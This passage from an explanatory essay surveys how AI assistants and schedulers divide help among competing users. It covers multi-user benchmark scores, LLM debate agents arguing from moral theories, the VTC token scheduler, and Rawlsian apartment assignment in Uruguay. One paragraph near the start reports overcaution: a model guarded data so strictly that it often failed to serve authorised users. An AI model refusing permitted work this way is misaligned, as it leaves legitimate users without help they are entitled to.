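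The next table gives percentage scores for four of the stronger models. The first column shows how well each model chose which requests to accept. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals both lower the score.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Serving authorised users | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
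| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol still made more errors when users' requests conflicted, carrying out 86.8% of instructions correctly, compared with 94.2% when the requests were compatible. It protected data almost perfectly, but in doing so it often failed to serve authorised users. Four older models all served authorised users better when the other people in the conversation were absent, and for GPT-5.2 the difference was 39 points. One user's attempt to trick an assistant can therefore leave an innocent user without help.

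None of these scores measures priority for the worst off. Suppose A is an intern whose files have disappeared the night before a deadline, C is a vice-president who wants some slides restyled, and the assistant has time for only one request. If it helps C, A ends at 10 and C at 80. If it helps A, A ends at 40 and C at 75. Maximin, every prioritarian rule and the utilitarian rule all favour helping A. The benchmark would mark helping A as wrong, because a vice-president has more authority than an intern. With ordinary weights in the formula above, the assistant should help C only if C's weight is more than six times A's. But the benchmark makes precedence absolute, so no amount of need on A's side could outweigh C's authority.

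Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with explicit rules, not how to balance preferences in general, and they present the hierarchy as a setting of the benchmark rather than a recommendation. Companies may well want an assistant that obeys it, and developers' own written rules also rank people by authority. But a high score doesn't show that a model would notice A's situation, and a model with a strong concern for the worst off might score badly. The meeting test doesn't measure concern for the worst off either, because a meeting counts as a success when it satisfies every required person's stated constraints, however inconvenient the hour is for one of them.

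The benchmark does provide evidence about an ability that any priority rule needs, which is keeping track of who said what. An assistant that mixes up its users' statements can hardly work out which of them is worst off. In a control experiment, a single organiser answered for all the participants from the same calendars, and the four older models' success rates were 15 to 32 points higher.

### Agents that argue from different theories

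In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether a model given a moral theory makes allocations that follow it. Two agents debated how a hospital should divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. Before each of three rounds, the first agent received passages from a classic text, such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* or Parfit on equality and priority. The second agent was either neutral or instructed to discriminate by race, age, sex and wealth. The 600 debates used the open models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

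A patient's welfare score was the share of the resources they needed that they received in any amount. A patient who needed a bed, a ventilator and nursing but received only the ventilator and nursing would score 0.67. The table shows the score of the worst-off patient in each agent's final proposal, averaged over debates.

| Theory given to first agent | First agent | Neutral opponent | First agent | Biased opponent |
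|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 0.418 | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 0.371 | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 0.525 | 0.615 | 0.185 |

Agents with Rawls's text did better for the worst-off patient than agents with a utilitarian text, but worse than those with Parfit's. Agents with Parfit's text also achieved the highest expected survival, ahead of the utilitarian ones. So an agent that argues from a theory doesn't necessarily find the allocation that the theory favours. Agents with Rawls's text may have fallen short partly because the text is mostly about institutions and gives little guidance on allocating beds.

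The results don't clearly show whether debate helped the worst off. Chaki and colleagues argue that the two agents together can reach a fairer allocation than either would alone. But the averages describe two separate final proposals, and a hospital would have to choose between them. Against the Rawlsian agent, the biased opponent still proposed leaving the worst-off patient with almost nothing. In the one debate reported in full, which used a utilitarian text, the lowest score fell from 0.50 in the first agent's opening proposal to 0.25 at the end. Both agents also allocated more of one medicine than existed (50 and 53 units, when there were only 45), and neither corrected the error.

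The welfare measure somewhat inflates even the better scores, because it counts one unit of a medicine as much as fifteen. An agent could therefore raise the minimum by giving everybody a token amount. The study's measure of prioritarianism isn't a prioritarian rule, because it uses fixed weights based on each patient's social disadvantage.

### Rules evolved for a simulated society

Instead of choosing a theory, researchers can search for written rules that make a group of agents do well. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents in two teams on a small grid, where they gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least. A language model repeatedly revised the agents' shared rules to raise a stability score:

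$$S=\max(0,\ 0.5P+0.3V-0.2C)$$

$P$ is how much of the projects the agents completed, $V$ is the fraction of agents that survived, and $C$ is the frequency of conflict.

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules were specific. The first was to deposit any needed resource immediately. Agents that followed the rules spent under 1% of their actions on talking or sharing, compared with 62% under the general principles. This is useful to operators because "deposit first" leaves a model less to interpret than "be helpful". A shared assistant might likewise do better with "finish any request that has waited three days" than with "help the worst off".

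The evolved rules did not help the worst-off agents. Kumar and colleagues describe the survival term as reflecting Rawls's concern for the least advantaged, but the overseer removes four of the six agents under any rules, so survival could never exceed a third. Conflict was already at zero under the general principles, which left only productivity to improve. One evolved rule requires each agent to keep its contribution above the level that leads to elimination, but the agents cannot all do this at once. If eliminated agents count as zero, maximin ranks all three sets of rules equally.

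The obvious next experiment would change the score, for instance from survival to the number of turns before the first elimination, and let the rules govern who is eliminated. Even then, six agents on a grid would provide little evidence about larger groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no existing system counts as a society of agents, which would need shared rules, autonomy, sustained interaction on a large scale, and members with their own objectives. A small team doesn't need the scale, but its agents do need separate objectives, whereas the two agents in the hospital debate represented theories rather than patients.

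### Simulated people and newer models

Most of these experiments involve no real people, so nobody in them could be badly off. The town's members are small language models, and a program plays the users in Muses-Bench's meetings. Simulating people can change the results a good deal. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model to play the users, the tested agents' success rate at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. Simulated users also state their constraints when the agent asks, whereas a real colleague who is struggling may say that everything is fine.

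*Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) tested a language model that chose how to combine a group's preferences into one recommendation. Its 284 human participants served only as judges, rating recommendations for fairness, satisfaction and consensus. No method of combining preferences was rated significantly fairer overall. Which one people found fairer depended on how the group was divided, such as whether it contained a minority. A single built-in rule may therefore seem fair to one team and unfair to another.

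In another variation on Muses-Bench, the prompt gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and explained that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of four models were unaffected, but the share of instructions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out correctly fell by 6.7 points. If a model defers to senior titles even when told not to, it might also fail to follow an instruction to put the worst-off user first when that user is an intern.

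The rankings of named models go out of date faster than the other findings. Every model in the town benchmark is from 2025 and those in the study of fair divisions are from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The comparison with a fixed rule should last longer, because anybody can rerun it on a new model.

A test of priority for the worst off could use A, B and C. Researchers would ask the model which colleague should come first and why, then give it the welfare numbers and ask which option its rule selects. Finally, they would have it spend the month's budget with the same facts scattered through ordinary messages. A model that picks option 2 from the table but spends nothing on A's work can identify what the rule requires but fails to apply it. Swapping A's and C's circumstances for a second month would help show whether the assistant was responding to need or favouring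 the same person regardless of need.

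## What services in use do when users compete

A short calculation can sometimes put the worst-off user first without a language model's judgement. Communication networks have long used one called max-min fairness, and researchers have since adapted it to the servers that run language models.

### Raising everyone's share together

Suppose a connection can carry 12 units of data a second, and three users want 2, 5 and 9. Progressive filling raises everyone's share at the same rate until the capacity runs out, but stops raising a user's share once it meets their request. When all three shares reach 2, the first user has everything they asked for and 6 units are left. The other two users split these equally, which brings each of them to 5. This meets the second user's request and uses up the capacity, so the third user gets 5 instead of 9.

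If we measure each user's welfare by the amount of data they receive, leximin also selects the division 2, 5 and 5. No user's useful share could grow without shrinking the share of someone who has the same amount or less. Reserving 4 units for each user would waste 2 units, because the first user wants only 2.

This rule doesn't reduce the total on a single connection, since any allocation that fills it carries 12 units, but it can in a larger network. Suppose A's data cross two links, with capacities of 12 and 6, while B uses only the first link and C only the second. All three shares rise together to 3, where A and C fill the second link. B's share then rises to 9, for a total of 15. The largest possible total is 18, which requires giving A nothing, B 12 and C 6.

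Progressive filling also resists exaggeration. In the first example, the third user would still get 5 after claiming to need 90. If the operator divided capacity in proportion to demand, the same claim would raise that user's share from 6.75 to about 11. However, a user can still gain by pretending to be two people. With two accounts, the third user would get 6.67 and the second user's share would fall to 3.33.

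### Counting tokens on a shared server

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reported that most shared language model servers handled requests in order of arrival. One client could slow down everyone else by sending a flood of requests. Many services limited each client's requests per minute, but such a limit turns requests away even when the server has spare capacity.

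Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps a count for each client. It adds 1 for every token the client sends and 2 for every token the model writes, because writing a token takes more server time. Whenever the server has room, VTC takes the next request from the waiting client with the lowest count. It updates the counts as the model writes, because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Linux has used a similar rule to divide a processor's time between programs.

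A client who has been away would return with a very low count and could then crowd out everyone else, so VTC raises the returning client's count to the lowest count among the clients already waiting. This largely avoids the problem of the late arrival who must catch up on years of service, but it also means a client can't save up credit by using little.

VTC can't keep clients exactly level, because it doesn't interrupt an answer once the model has started writing. Sheng and colleagues prove that, if clients $f$ and $g$ both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive differs by at most

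$$|W_f-W_g|\le 2\max(w_p L,\ w_q M)$$

Here $w_p$ and $w_q$ are the weights of 1 and 2, $L$ is the longest request a client can send, and $M$ is the number of tokens the server can hold at once. On a server that holds 10,000 tokens, the limit is 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 52 requests with 256 tokens in each direction. The limit doesn't grow with time, so a gap that is large over a minute is small over a month.

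Sheng and colleagues tested the scheduler on ten minutes of traffic based on records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They treated each of 27 models on the site, rather than each person, as a client. A client's gap is how far its service fell behind the best-served client's or its own unmet demand, whichever was smaller. The table shows the sum of all clients' gaps.

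| Scheduler | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Lowest count, no adjustment on return | 324 | 750 | 778 |
| VTC | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |

VTC reduced the average gap by 42% compared with serving requests in order of arrival, without reducing the server's output. It also limited sharp rises in response time to clients who asked for more than their share, whereas under the older method they affected everyone.

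The limit of five requests a minute produced the smallest gaps but cut output by more than half. Much of this is levelling down, because the server refused requests it had time to answer.

Duru, a later scheduler that cut the worst delays for agents, compares how far each agent's whole job has fallen behind an equal share. Neither scheduler has information about what the work is for.

### Equal service and unequal need

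An operator that compares tokens or delays doesn't have to rank people's lives. Service received is a resource measure, like Rawls's primary goods, and the server can record it without asking anyone. But two clients can get equal shares even when one needs the service far more. VTC treats A and C alike even if A is preparing a patient's discharge instructions and C is generating birthday poems.

A service could instead meet the same proportion of each user's demand. In the first network example, the users would get 1.5, 3.75 and 6.75, or 75% of what each asked for. Although this may seem to take better account of need, proportional division rewards exaggeration, and a large demand isn't necessarily an urgent one.

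VTC can also give clients fixed weights. A client with twice the weight of another gets twice the service when both have requests waiting. Sheng and colleagues present this as a way to serve different tiers of client. An operator could use the same setting to favour a hospital over a hobbyist, but somebody would have to decide that the hospital needed more service and check that the account belonged to a hospital.

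The operator also has to decide who counts as a client. If each company has one account, an employee of a large company may get far less than a freelancer, but if each employee has an account, the large company gets most of the server's capacity. Max-min fairness does not determine this choice, which can matter more than the choice of scheduler.

### Assigning apartments in Uruguay

Some housing cooperatives in Uruguay already use a rule that protects the worst-placed family. The families help build the apartments and then divide them without using prices. National regulations call for random assignment unless all the families agree on another procedure. Many families particularly want to avoid a result where some get their favourite apartment while others get one near the bottom of their list.

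Cooperatives used to assign apartments by lot, without considering anyone's preferences. They then adopted MTAV, a procedure designed by researchers at the University of Uruguay's engineering school. Each family ranks all the apartments. MTAV finds the assignments that give the worst-placed family an apartment as high on its own list as possible, then picks the one with the best total ranking. This is maximin with a utilitarian tie-break, much like the rule in the simulated factory.

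*Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2022) proposes a refinement that gives each family a lottery over apartments. It first minimises the highest probability that any family gets its last choice, then the second-highest, and so on. It then does the same for the probability of getting one of the last two choices, then one of the last three, until it has fixed every probability. There is always exactly one solution, which a computer can find by solving a series of linear programmes.

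The comparison used the real preferences of 408 families in 24 cooperatives. The Rawlsian rule improves only slightly on MTAV. Both rules leave the worst-placed family equally far down its list, because MTAV already minimises that distance. In nine cooperatives, though, the Rawlsian rule puts fewer families in that position. In one cooperative of 26 families, two families get their 13th choice under MTAV and only one does under the Rawlsian rule. However, the Rawlsian rule also means that fewer families can expect their first choice.

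The gain is much larger when compared with probabilistic serial, a standard rule in economic theory. Under that rule, all families build up probability at the same speed, each for its favourite apartment that is still available. It resembles progressive filling but can leave a family with some chance of an apartment it ranked last. The table shows the lowest-ranked apartment that any family could receive in four of the cooperatives.

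| Families | Rawlsian rule or MTAV | Probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6th choice | 6th choice |
| 28 | 8th choice | 28th choice |
| 39 | 14th choice | 39th choice |
| 42 | 33rd choice | 42nd choice |

Under probabilistic serial, at least one family risked getting its last choice in 22 of the 24 cooperatives, compared with three under the Rawlsian rule. In the cooperative with 39 families, probabilistic serial would on average leave eight families with their 15th choice or worse. On average, 35% of families were clearly better off under the Rawlsian rule and 9% under probabilistic serial. For most of the others, which rule was better depended on how strongly they preferred some apartments to others.

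The improvement depends on families wanting different apartments. When Demeulemeester and Pereyra simulated unrelated preferences, the worst placement was on average 29% of the way down a family's list under the Rawlsian rule and 96% under probabilistic serial. When nearly everyone ranked the apartments alike, the figures were 97% and 100%. A meeting assistant faces the same limit if every colleague wants Tuesday morning and nobody wants Friday evening.

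Families could also try to manipulate such a rule. A family that expects its sixth choice could move that apartment to the bottom of its list, so that giving it to them would look like the worst result. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that a rule that minimises the worst placement cannot offer even weak protection against false rankings. They know of no family that has tried this under MTAV, and think it would be hard to benefit from without knowing the other families' lists.

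The rule also treats an eighth choice as equally bad for everyone. One family might be happy with its eighth choice, while another's third choice is up a flight of stairs that a grandparent can't climb. Demeulemeester and Pereyra had only rankings, so they couldn't measure how much welfare any family gained or lost.

### What developers tell their models

Language model developers publish documents on how their models should treat the people who instruct them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduces a revision of the company's rules, organised around five values that start with faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.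 Priority among these three parties therefore depends on their role.

This order doesn't settle a dispute between A and C, who are both users. The nearest rule, as the blogger thezvi describes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, is that a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level of authority. The example is a single user who tells the model not to let them order sweets and later changes their mind. If the rule were applied literally to two users, C could take over A's work just by writing last. That would be a poor way to divide a budget, and a rule about one person changing their mind gives little support for it.

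Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI's value of care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. This gives a model a reason to notice when one user is in trouble, but it doesn't determine how much another user should give up to help.

Two examples in OpenAI's document suggest how a model might handle what it learns about need. A model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. In the other example, which thezvi quotes, a model ordering food finds an old email that mentions a severe peanut allergy and should ask the user before telling the restaurant. Both examples have only one user. In a shared channel they conflict, because an explanation that lets C correct a mistake may also expose something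 private about A. Asking A privately first seems better.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out a similar order for the company's model Claude. Anthropic comes first, then operators (the businesses and developers who build products on Claude), then users. Anthropic says the order isn't strict, and users have some entitlements that no operator can remove. Whether somebody counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on who or what they are. A vice-president who types a request into a team channel would therefore normally be a user, as an intern would. The benchmark that ranked colleagues by job title was testing a rule that the operator had added.

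Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the needs of those it is helping and to consider each user's long-term wellbeing. It distinguishes these people from others whose interests matter but whom Claude doesn't represent, such as the other side in a negotiation. The order of roles, however, doesn't rank users by need.

An operator can supply such a ranking. Anthropic tells Claude to follow operators' instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one. "Help whoever has waited longest" and "finish the directors' requests first" would both almost certainly qualify. In practice, then, an agent ranks users by need mainly when an operator has told it to.

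Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, but accepts that rules work better when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. A shared budget creates this incentive, so operators have good reason to write down how the assistant should divide it. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so an operator should test the instruction before relying on it.

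### Users whom the records miss

A service's records show how many tokens a user received and how long they waited, but not how much the wait harmed them. The records can also make a badly served user look satisfied. Suppose the assistant has failed A so often that A now sends it only two easy requests a week and does everything else by hand. The assistant completes both requests. Sheng and colleagues' measure takes the smaller of a client's unmet demand and their shortfall in service, so A's gap is zero. C, who sends 50 requests and gets 40 done, appears to be worse off.

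Continued use isn't good evidence of welfare either. A may keep using the assistant because the company has cancelled the alternatives, and a family may accept its 14th-choice apartment because it has spent years helping to build the block. An operator could find some of the people the records miss by contacting users who now make fewer requests and asking them why.
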